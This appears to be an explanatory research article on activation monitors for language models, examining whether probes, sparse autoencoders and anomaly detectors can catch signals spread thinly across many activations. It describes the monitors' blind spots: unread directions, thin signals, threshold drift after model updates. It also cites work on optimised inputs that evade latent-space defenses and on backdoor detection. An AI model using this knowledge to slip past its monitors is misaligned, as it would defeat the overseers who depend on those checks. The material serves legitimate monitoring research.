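# Can activation monitors detect signals spread across many weak activations?

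## What do activation monitors measure, and what is a spread signal?

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a 1,000-token prompt yields about 130 million numbers before the model starts its reply. An activation monitor, sometimes called a latent-space monitor, is a program that reads some of these numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they look harmful or unusual.

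Such monitors add little computation because they rely on activations the model already computes, and AI companies have begun to use them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for cyberattack requests, and its findings informed the monitors Google DeepMind runs in Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that runs an activation monitor before classifiers that need more computation. In a trial, the whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

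A monitor can detect a large change in the activations more easily than an effect made of many small changes, each too weak to stand out. Whether it detects such an effect depends on exactly which number it computes. "Many small changes" also has no clear meaning until we specify which quantities are changing.

### Activations, features and superposition

An activation with n entries is a vector, or a point in n-dimensional space. A direction is a vector of length 1 in that space. We measure an activation along a direction by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in which researchers mostly assume that a network represents a property of its input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, as a direction, and that the measurement along that direction indicates how strongly the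 property is present. Such a property is called a feature.

Networks appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that they do this by representing features along almost perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, some features can cause a false reading of another, which is called interference.

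Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example with five features in a plane. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart. Direction 1 is (1, 0) and direction 2 is (0.31, 0.95). When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum, (1.31, 0.95). Measuring along direction 1 then gives 1.31 instead of the true strength of 1, because feature 2 adds 0.31 of interference. If only feature 1 is present, measuring along direction 2 gives 0.31 even though feature 2 is absent.

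Rearranging the directions does not remove this overlap. Shi and colleagues show that for d directions in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, are at least d(d − m)/m. For five directions in a plane the limit is 7.5, which the pentagon already reaches. Networks can still work because only a few features are present at once. In another of the survey's examples, three features share a plane at angles of 120°. If only one is present, discarding the negative readings recovers it exactly. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this state from one with no features present.

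Even on harmless text, a monitor's reading along almost any direction includes small contributions from whatever else is present, so its alarm threshold must be higher than this background.

### Three kinds of monitor

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. Engineers run texts marked harmful or harmless through the model, save the activations from one layer, and fit a weight for every entry so that harmful texts score higher. In the simplest version, each token's score is the weighted sum w · x + b, and the text's score is the average over all its tokens. A linear probe therefore measures activations along only one direction, that of w. To set the threshold, the engineers score a batch of harmless texts and choose a value that only an acceptable share of them exceed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*,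 study a typical arrangement, in which the threshold is set so that 1% of benign prompts reach it and is then kept fixed.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the matching directions to rebuild the original. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature values. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance, with the remainder left as reconstruction error.

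To raise an alarm, a monitor either watches one chosen feature or feeds the feature values to a classifier, which does need labels. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a deployed monitor in which a classifier uses the 32,768 features of a frozen encoder to mark personal data in user messages. The threshold works as it does for a probe. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the threshold so that at most 5% of benign validation prompts exceed it.

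An anomaly detector learns only from normal activations and flags activations that lie far from them. The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), which measures distance from the normal average, μ, relative to ordinary variation. Σ records how much the entries normally vary and how they vary together. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used this score for mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produces for a different reason than usual. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, used a related score to detect backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a trigger is in the input. They fitted their detector to 200 clean examples. To set the threshold, they scored each example with a detector fitted to the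 other 199 and took the 90th percentile of those scores, aiming for a 10% false alarm rate. In the backdoor tests, each model's average false alarm rate was between 12% and 16%.

A threshold fixes the false alarm rate only under the conditions in which it was set. Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold unchanged while the underlying language model went through a routine update. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts scoring above the threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. This problem did not show up in the AUROC, the most common quality measure for detectors, which never moved by more than 0.0058 in their main tests. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

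In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) describes a monitor on a tool-using agent that reached an AUROC of 0.92. Yet at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent had carried out a planted instruction at least once. Gao also calculates that certifying a 5% limit on the false alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05.

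A check with a 5% false alarm rate, run on ten independent scores, raises at least one false alarm 40.1% of the time. Checking many scores separately therefore requires a higher threshold for each one to keep false alarms rare, and weak signals are the first to fall below it.

### Concentrated and spread signals

Here, a signal is the change that an event causes in the activations, compared with normal running. A concentrated signal is large in one or a few coordinates, while a spread signal consists of small changes in many coordinates. These descriptions depend on the basis, which is the set of perpendicular directions chosen as axes. The same signal can be concentrated in one basis and spread in another.

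A two-dimensional example shows how the choice of axes can spread a change across coordinates. A change of length 1 along the first axis has coordinates (1, 0). If we rotate both axes 45° clockwise, the change itself stays the same, but it now lies midway between the axes and its coordinates become (0.71, 0.71). With more dimensions, the coordinates can be smaller. In four dimensions, some choice of axes gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B, the same change can have 4,096 coordinates of 1/64 each.

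| Dimensions | Largest coordinate with one axis along the change | Largest coordinate with the change spread evenly | Sum of squares in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.016 | 1 |

A max test raises an alarm when any single coordinate is extreme, so its result depends on the choice of axes. An energy test raises an alarm when the sum of squared coordinates is too large, and that sum stays the same when the axes are rotated. Which test works better against background noise depends on how many coordinates the signal occupies. Spread makes no difference to a linear probe whose weights match the signal, so the probe can detect a signal even when no single neuron moves much. For example, with weights (0.71, 0.71), the change (0.71, 0.71) scores about 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, its full length.

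Neurons are the most obvious axes, but signals often don't look simple along them. Shi and colleagues use the same 45° rotation to show two neurons that each respond to two features, even though the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about sparse autoencoders, where few features are active on a given token but the activation itself is not sparse. One active feature can shift thousands of neurons slightly, so the feature is concentrated in the dictionary but spread over the neurons. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions isn't strictly a basis, because the same vector can be written in more than one way, and this makes "spread" even vaguer.

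Unlike rotation, rescaling the axes can change lengths and angles. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that the overlap between feature directions depends on the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. Anomaly detectors are designed to change the metric. Suppose a signal adds 1 to each of two coordinates, and the first normally varies by 10 while the second normally varies by 0.1. In units of normal variation, the signal is (0.1, 10), so a change that was evenly spread is now concentrated in the second coordinate. Min and colleagues divide by normal variation because, they report, the most telling anomalies are in entries that hardly vary on clean text.

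A signal can be spread across tokens as well as across directions within one activation. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) has a natural example in sycophantic replies, where many tokens each carry a little of the flattery. Which signals a monitor detects depends on how it combines the token scores. In a text of 1,000 tokens, raising the score of one token by 10 raises the average by only 0.01. Raising every token's score by 0.1 raises the average by 0.1 but barely changes the maximum.

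Designers have made different choices about averaging across tokens. Kramár and colleagues moved from averages towards maxima because averaging over a long input dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window of tokens during training so that one stray high score does not get a whole exchange flagged. Sparse autoencoders normally work on one token position at a time, but a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes a version that averages activations over a whole turn of the conversation. The stated reason is the unwieldy number of feature values in a transcript, not the detection of weak signals.

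A signal can also be spread across layers. Templeton and colleagues worry about "cross-layer superposition", in which a feature is represented across several layers. Some monitors combine layers. The probes of Cunningham and colleagues can take activations from several layers joined end to end, and the detector of Min and colleagues combines one distance per layer into a single score, which can be high even if no single layer is extreme. But pooling can also weaken detection. For one backdoor in a 48-layer model, a single late layer separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.989, while the pooled detector missed 10% of the triggered inputs.

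### Thin signals and unread signals

A signal is thin, for a given monitor, if it changes the score so little that no threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate detects it. Suppose a probe's scores on harmless text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which gives a false alarm rate of 1%. A signal that adds 0.1 to the score raises the alarm rate from 1% to 1.3%. A signal is unread if it lies in directions that the monitor does not measure. If a probe measures only the first coordinate, a change of (0, 50) does not affect its score, even though this change is 500 times as large as the thin one.

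Averaging over more tokens helps when a signal is thin. If 100 tokens each carry the extra 0.1 and their noise is independent, the noise in the average shrinks to 0.1, the same size as the signal. Averaging doesn't help with an unread signal, because that signal adds nothing to the score. Detecting it requires measuring something other than the current score.

Monitors differ greatly in how much of the activations they read. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B reads one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. A monitor built on the feature values of a sparse autoencoder misses anything in the reconstruction error. A full Mahalanobis detector measures every direction at its layer, including those that carry only a small part of a signal, but it doesn't read other layers or tokens. Min and colleagues, for instance, look only at the last token of the prompt. What a monitor can recover also depends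 on whether its readout is linear. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which two rarely present features share one dimension with opposite signs. A linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, while a simple nonlinear one recovers both almost perfectly. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

The two conditions can also have the same effect on the probe's score. A change of length 10 whose direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with the probe's adds 0.1 to the score, the same as the thin signal above. It would add 10 to the score of a probe aligned with it.

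The best-known negative result about activation monitors comes from *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026), which showed that optimised inputs can defeat both probes and anomaly detectors. Some probe designs held up better than others, and evasion made the model worse at a complex task, writing database queries. The result does not by itself show that the inputs evaded detection by spreading a signal across many weak activations, since a large change in directions the monitor doesn't read would also go undetected.

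## How can many small changes add up to a large change in behaviour?

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the products. If many of these numbers change slightly and the changes all push the sum in the same direction, the sum can change a lot. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this fact to explain why tiny alterations can make an image classifier fail. In one example, a large network changed its answer even though no pixel changed by more than about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

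### Aligned and random shifts

The same argument applies to activations as to pixels. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates. A readout that gives each coordinate a weight of 1/64 or −1/64 measures the activation along a direction of length 1, because the squared weights add up to 1. If every coordinate shifts by 0.1 with the same sign as its weight, each shift adds 0.1/64, or about 0.0016, to the output, and all 4,096 together add 6.4.

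If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, here 64, so the output moves by only about 64 × 0.0016 = 0.1. The two changes are equally long as vectors (0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4) and differ only in how much of that length lies along the readout.

| Change to the activation | Largest shift in one coordinate | Length of the change | Effect on the output |
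|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, signs aligned with the weights | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| All coordinates, random signs | 0.1 | 6.4 | about 0.1 |
| One coordinate only | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |

A single coordinate would have to move by about 410 to match the aligned change. If each coordinate normally varies by about 1, a shift of 0.1 would not stand out in any one of them, though a test that pools the coordinates may still detect it.

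The signs of the shifts don't all have to match the weights. If a share p of them match, the output moves by 6.4 × (2p − 1). At p = 50% this is zero, apart from the random fluctuation of about 0.1. At p = 58% it is about 1, ten times the typical effect of random signs, even though 42% of the shifts push the output the wrong way.

Aligned shifts move a readout's output more than random shifts do, and the difference grows with the number of coordinates. If the readout has length 1 and equal weights, n aligned shifts of 0.1 move the output by 0.1 × √n, which is 1 for 100 coordinates and 100 for a million. Random shifts of the same size move it by about 0.1 regardless of n. Goodfellow and colleagues give growth proportional to n because they hold the average size of a weight fixed, whereas the weights in a readout of length 1 shrink as n grows.

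Their experiments used images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which aligned shifts of 0.25 per pixel raised to 99%. In a deeper network, shifts of the same size caused errors on 89.4% of images. Training networks of this kind on images with random pixel noise of up to 0.25 barely made them more resistant. Their error rate on aligned shifts was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on aligned shifts brought it down to 17.9%. Random noise averages to zero along any fixed set of weights, so a network can train on a great deal of it without ever encountering shifts that align with its weights.

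The argument is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for a deep network. Many networks are linear within each of many regions of possible inputs, and the argument assumes that an image and its altered version fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false. The two images fell in different regions, and the network was much less linear along the harmful direction than along a random one. Adding up small contributions therefore explains a single sum, but a deep network has many sums with nonlinear steps between them, and those steps can enlarge or remove a change.

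### Interference between features

Superposition gives small contributions another way to add up, because many features can each add a little interference to the reading of one. If h is the activation, v_j the direction of feature j and a_j the strength of that feature, then

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), where the sum runs over every feature i other than j.

The first term is the true strength of feature j. The second is interference from the other active features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. The arithmetic is the same as before, with features in place of coordinates and overlaps in place of weights.

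Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. The sparse autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 active features per token, so suppose that feature j is absent and 300 other features are present at strength 1. If their overlaps with feature j have random signs, the interference is about √300/64, or 0.27. If all the overlaps are positive, it is about 300/64, or 4.7, and feature j seems strongly present. Much weaker features can have the same effect if there are enough of them. With 4,096 features at strength 0.1, all overlapping positively with feature j, the interference is about 6.4.

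Natural inputs usually keep this term small because most features are absent, and those present have overlaps of mixed sign that partly cancel. Training probably helps too, because interference between features that often occur together reduces accuracy, which pushes their directions apart. Training has no such effect on combinations of features that never occur in the training data. An unusual input can therefore activate many features whose overlaps with feature j all have the same sign and so add up.

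Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this account in networks small enough to calculate the interference exactly. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence in total. The network compressed the input through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes, for example 2 dimensions for 6 classes or 30 for 90, so the class directions had to overlap. It then gave each class a score. Because the correct answer could be found by adding up the evidence, the researchers could check after each change to the input whether the network had made a mistake or the correct answer had changed.

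The researchers used only the overlaps to calculate which pattern of small input changes should most raise one class's score relative to another's. They then ran a standard search for changes that caused mistakes. The changes it found closely matched the predicted pattern, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 in the smallest network and 0.92 in the largest, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network a search that follows the slope of the output is led almost automatically towards the predicted pattern.

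The comparison with networks that had no superposition is stronger evidence. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempts produced a mistake. In a 2-dimensional bottleneck, raising the number of classes from 2 to 8 reduced accuracy under worst-case changes from 98.7% to 11.1%. With 5 dimensions and the same ratios of classes to dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%. At both sizes, more classes per dimension made the networks more fragile, but at the higher ratios the larger bottleneck remained more accurate.

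The researchers also tested whether harmful changes found for one network worked on another trained from a different random starting point. When the evidence for different classes was independent, only 5% did. This rose to 33% when classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, and to 98% when the co-occurrence pattern linked all the classes in a ring. The similarity of the networks' overlaps rose in the same order. Regularities in the data can therefore give separately trained networks the same harmful combinations.

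In image classifiers, the evidence is stronger when the bottleneck is tighter. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four sets of images, with a bottleneck just before the final class scores. They tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted the side effects of each change that caused a mistake, meaning its effects on classes other than the original and new answers. For example, one change that switched the answer from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. For 10 classes, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 with 2 dimensions but only 0.16 with 10. For 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

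The bottleneck badly damaged the network with the highest correlation, which classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the version with 10 dimensions. The effect can also appear without an artificial bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can make a network use fewer dimensions than it has. As the researchers strengthened this penalty, the number of dimensions carrying 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

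Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of fragility but not necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier supports this conclusion, because it had a single readout, and so no competing features to store, but aligned shifts still made it misclassify digits. Superposition creates more ways for small changes to line up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They made the features rarer so that the networks would store more of them in superposition, then measured the damage from a worst-case input change one tenth as long as the average input. The damage increased with the number of features per dimension,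 except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

They also tested the relationship in reverse. Networks trained to withstand worst-case changes stored fewer features per dimension, and features in an ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much on average as those in a robust one. Some robust networks withstood more than their level of superposition would predict, so how the features overlap seems to matter as well as how much.

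For a realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist changes of different sizes. Nobody can count such a network's features directly, so they measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions contain less superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't alter superposition directly in ResNet18, so this experiment can't show how much of the network's fragility superposition causes.

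The autoencoders also gave a rough picture of how widely a harmful change spreads, which depended on how the image was altered and on the stage of the network. In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, while an image altered by a many-step search activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. In the first stage, the increase was only from 36 to 40. Images altered in a single step activated 128 features in the last stage, almost the same as ordinary images.

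### What suppresses small changes

Networks also contain mechanisms that remove small changes. A common one is the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks learn a negative bias, a constant that lowers the input before it reaches the ReLU. This pushes weak false readings below zero, so the ReLU removes them.

The pentagon from the previous section shows how a bias blocks interference and when it fails. Neighbouring features overlap by 0.31. Suppose each feature has a bias of −0.35. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the reading of feature 1 is 0.31 − 0.35, which is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. If both neighbours of feature 1 are present at that strength, their contributions add up to 0.62, and the ReLU outputs 0.27 even though feature 1 is absent. Gorton and Lewis explain that a bias protects the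 network only while the total interference stays below the bias's magnitude, and that an unusual combination of features can push the total above any fixed threshold.

The effect of many small changes also depends on whether they are added together before or after a threshold is applied. If 4,096 units each receive an extra 0.1 and each has to exceed 0.35, none of them passes anything on. If a single unit first adds the changes with aligned weights of 1/64, it receives 6.4 and passes on the 6.05 above the threshold.

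Real language models seem to suppress small changes, at least random ones. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations that a small version of GPT-2 had computed from ordinary text and rotated them in random directions at an early layer, keeping their length fixed. The model's next-token predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a large change that moves the activation by about two thirds of its own length. The same rotations had more effect on random activations than on real ones.

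The response to random changes stays almost flat at first and then rises as the changes get larger. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. A linear response would also be weak, because random changes mostly cancel, but it would grow steadily from the start.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the edge of a plateau by moving an activation step by step from its value for one prompt to its value for another. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Along the way, hundreds or thousands of units switched between positive and negative, yet the output usually crossed only one boundary. The jump was sharper in larger models and after longer training,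 and absent in untrained models. For prompts with similar meanings, the output changed more evenly. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Within a plateau, many small internal changes can leave the behaviour almost unchanged, but near a boundary one more small change can alter it a lot. The effect of a change therefore depends on where the activation started as well as on the size of the change.

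The suppression builds up over many layers. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that every additional layer in GPT-2 Large flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. To find the source, Shinkle and Heimersheim held parts of the network fixed. Fixing the output of the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference, but fixing the output of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus entirely. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in 5 of 7 major open models, where neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions.

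In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They describe the activations of natural text as lying in separate basins, regions in which later layers pull nearby activations closer together. Artificial activations inserted into the models behaved more and more like natural ones as they passed through further layers. Crossing from one basin to another changes behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving a single token's activation into a "refusal" basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

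It is less clear how well this protection works for unusual combinations of features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of sparse autoencoder features and did not find the plateaus that surround real activations. Finlayson and colleagues tested other kinds of artificial activation in larger models and found that some of these lie in basins, although not in separate ones as activations from natural text do. If the GPT-2 result holds more widely, suppression is weakest for the same unfamiliar combinations that cause the most interference.

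Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, come closest to comparing a spread change with a concentrated one, though none of these experiments does so directly. They chose directions likely to represent features, such as gender, wealth or the language of a text, and measured how far an activation must move before the output changes by a set amount. Then they divided the movement between two such directions. Their model of the response adds up the components of the change, each raised to a power p. If p = 2, the effect depends only on the total length of the change, so dividing it makes no difference. If p is larger, a divided change has less effect than a concentrated one of the same length.

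For these directions, the median p was 2.3 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 2 for random directions. Results in five other models were similar. At p = 2.3, a change split evenly between two equally sensitive features must be about 5% longer to have the same effect as a change to one of them alone. If the formula also held for 100 features, which the researchers did not test, the change would have to be 35% longer. Spreading a change would therefore weaken it modestly, but far too little to make it harmless. The true p may be higher, because directions that only roughly match the real features pull the estimate towards 2. In an artificial network whose features were known exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4. At p = 3, a change spread across 100 features would have to be 115% longer.

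The causes of plateaus remain disputed. Heimersheim and Mendel expected them because a network that computes with overlapping features needs a way to correct errors. A reader replied that a network working normally, with features as directions, would give the same results without superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel had also reported that changes towards another real activation took effect sooner than random changes, which they attributed to the random changes being spread across more features. According to a later note on the report, a flaw in the comparison may account for much of that difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general robustness learned in training.

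A model that shows a strong plateau for random changes can still be sensitive to changes in particular directions. By one measure, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that changes along the most sensitive directions they tested had up to about 70 times the effect of changes along the least sensitive. In thousands of dimensions, a random change has only a tiny component along any particular direction, so tests with random changes mostly miss the sensitive ones.

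### Many modest shifts or one large jump

A harmful total can also arise by chance. Whether it then comes from many small contributions or one large one depends on how often large contributions occur.

A distribution has light tails if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, as in a bell curve. By Cramér's theorem, if n independent contributions come from the same light-tailed distribution, the probability that their average exceeds some level x above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−n·I(x)). The rate I(x) is the largest value of tx − log E[e^(tX)] over all numbers t, where X is a single contribution and E denotes the expected value. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the rate is x²/2. A companion result shows that when such a rare average occurs, all the contributions have almost always shifted a little in the same direction.

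Suppose there are 100 contributions of this kind. Their total is usually within 10 or 20 of zero, and it exceeds 50 about 3 times in 10 million. When it does, the average contribution is about 0.5, or half a standard deviation, and few individual values are unusual. A single contribution of 50 could produce the same total, but the probability of that is around 10^−545. Similarly, in the rare event that the 4,096 random signs move the output by 1, about 58% of them match the signs of the weights, and no single shift is larger than usual.

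Large values are much less rare with heavy tails than with a bell curve. Suppose each of 100 contributions has a random sign and exceeds a size s with probability 1/s³, for any s above 1. The total then has a standard deviation of about 17. It exceeds 200 roughly 6 times in a million, whereas a bell curve with the same standard deviation would put the probability below 10^−30. When the total does exceed 200, it is nearly always because one contribution is close to 200 while the other 99 are ordinary. Probabilists call this the principle of one big jump, and it applies only far from the average. A total of about 50 still comes mostly from many modest contributions.

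Researchers don't yet know whether changes in a language model's behaviour come mostly from many small contributions or from one or a few large ones. The answer also affects estimates of how often a model produces rare outputs. Large contributions are more likely when features are usually absent but occasionally strong, and more likely still when thresholds remove small changes. Stevinson et al. and Gorton and Lewis studied artificial data and images, so their results can't show how interference is distributed over ordinary text.

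Both rules also assume that the contributions are independent, which is doubtful in a network. An unfamiliar language or file format, for example, can shift many coordinates at once. Suppose each of the 4,096 shifts of 0.1 still has a random sign, but any two contributions to the output have a correlation of 0.01. That correlation would be hard to notice in a single pair, but across the more than 8 million pairs it raises the typical movement of the output from 0.1 to about 0.65. A shared cause can therefore align many small changes without an attacker or the extreme luck that independent contributions would need.

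Both rules describe the most probable way to reach a rare total when the contributions are random. An input chosen by an optimiser need not follow either rule, because the optimiser selects inputs for the total they reach, however improbable they are. The probability that all 4,096 signs match the weights by chance is about 10^−1233, so random testing would almost certainly never find that case. An optimiser that selects for a large output can still reach it, because each additional matching sign raises the output a little.

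Whether an optimised change is spread or concentrated depends largely on how it is limited. If no coordinate may move by more than 0.1, a large total change must be spread across many coordinates. If the limit applies instead to the sum of the absolute shifts, the largest effect comes from putting the whole change into the coordinate with the largest weight. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change in each pixel, so the spread of their alterations partly reflects that limit. A monitor's designers can't predict which form an optimised input will take from whether accidental failures are mostly spread or mostly concentrated.

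## When is a spread signal harder to detect than a concentrated one?

Statisticians study this question with a simplified model of n coordinates, each containing independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A signal adds a fixed shift to some of the coordinates. A test has to decide whether any shift is present, which is easier than locating it. For a monitor, each coordinate would be one entry of an activation, measured as a departure from its average on harmless text and divided by its standard deviation on that text. Real activations fit this model poorly, but it lets us calculate exactly how spreading a signal affects each kind of test.

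### Four tests

The max test uses the largest coordinate, ignoring signs. With n = 4,096, noise alone typically produces a largest value of about 3.8. Keeping false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of about 4.7, which noise in any one coordinate exceeds with a probability of about 0.01/4,096, or 2.4 in a million.

The energy test adds up the squares of all n coordinates. Noise alone gives a sum of about n, with a standard deviation of √(2n). In this example, those values are 4,096 and 90.5. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. A shift of length L adds L² to the expected sum, however many coordinates share it. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) notes that this test has the highest guaranteed detection rate when the tester knows only the shift's minimum length.

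A projection measures the data along one chosen direction, as a linear probe does. The noise in this number has a standard deviation of 1, so the 1% alarm level is 2.33. The projection moves by the shift's full length if the shift lies exactly along the chosen direction, so the tester has to know that direction in advance.

Higher criticism counts how many coordinates are moderately extreme. The name comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told in his 1976 class notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the count itself. A coordinate's p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a value at least as extreme. If F(α) is the share of coordinates with p-values of at most α, the score at level α is

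√n · (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

This score is the surplus of significant results, measured in standard deviations. For the psychologist it is −0.43. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) takes the largest score over all significance levels up to some limit, such as 1/2, so the tester doesn't have to decide what counts as "moderately extreme".

The smallest p-values make this maximum erratic. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated the alarm levels for 5,000 coordinates of pure noise. A false alarm rate of 1% required a level of 9.88, and 0.1% required 30.4. When they ignored p-values below 1/n, the levels fell to 3.97 and 5.02. This modified version is therefore much better at detecting a surplus of moderate values, but it cannot detect a single extreme coordinate,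 however large. In the original version at the 1% level, a single coordinate can push the score above 9.88 if its p-value is below about 0.01/n, which is nearly the same condition as in the max test, but a surplus of moderate values rarely pushes the score that high.

### The same shift in one coordinate or in all of them

Suppose a shift has a total length of 6.4, the same as the previous section's aligned shift of 0.1 per coordinate, which moved a readout a long way. The table gives the probability that each test detects the shift at a 1% false alarm rate.

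| Shift in 4,096 coordinates | Total length | Max test | Energy test | Projection on the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 in one coordinate | 6.4 | 95% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 3.2 in each of 4 | 6.4 | 24% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1.6 in each of 16 | 6.4 | 2.5% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 in every coordinate | 6.4 | 1.1% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 in every coordinate | 19.2 | 2.2% | 94% | over 99.9% |

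The max test nearly always detects the shift when it is in one coordinate, but misses it three times out of four when it is divided among four coordinates. When the shift is divided so that each coordinate gets 0.1, the alarm rate is almost the same as with no shift.

The energy test detects this shift poorly however it is distributed across the coordinates. The shift adds 6.4², or about 41, to a sum that normally varies by 90.5, so the score moves by only 0.45 standard deviations. If the shift grows to 0.3 per coordinate, it adds 369 and the score moves by about 4 standard deviations. The max test's result still barely changes, because raising a coordinate by 0.3 rarely takes it past 4.7.

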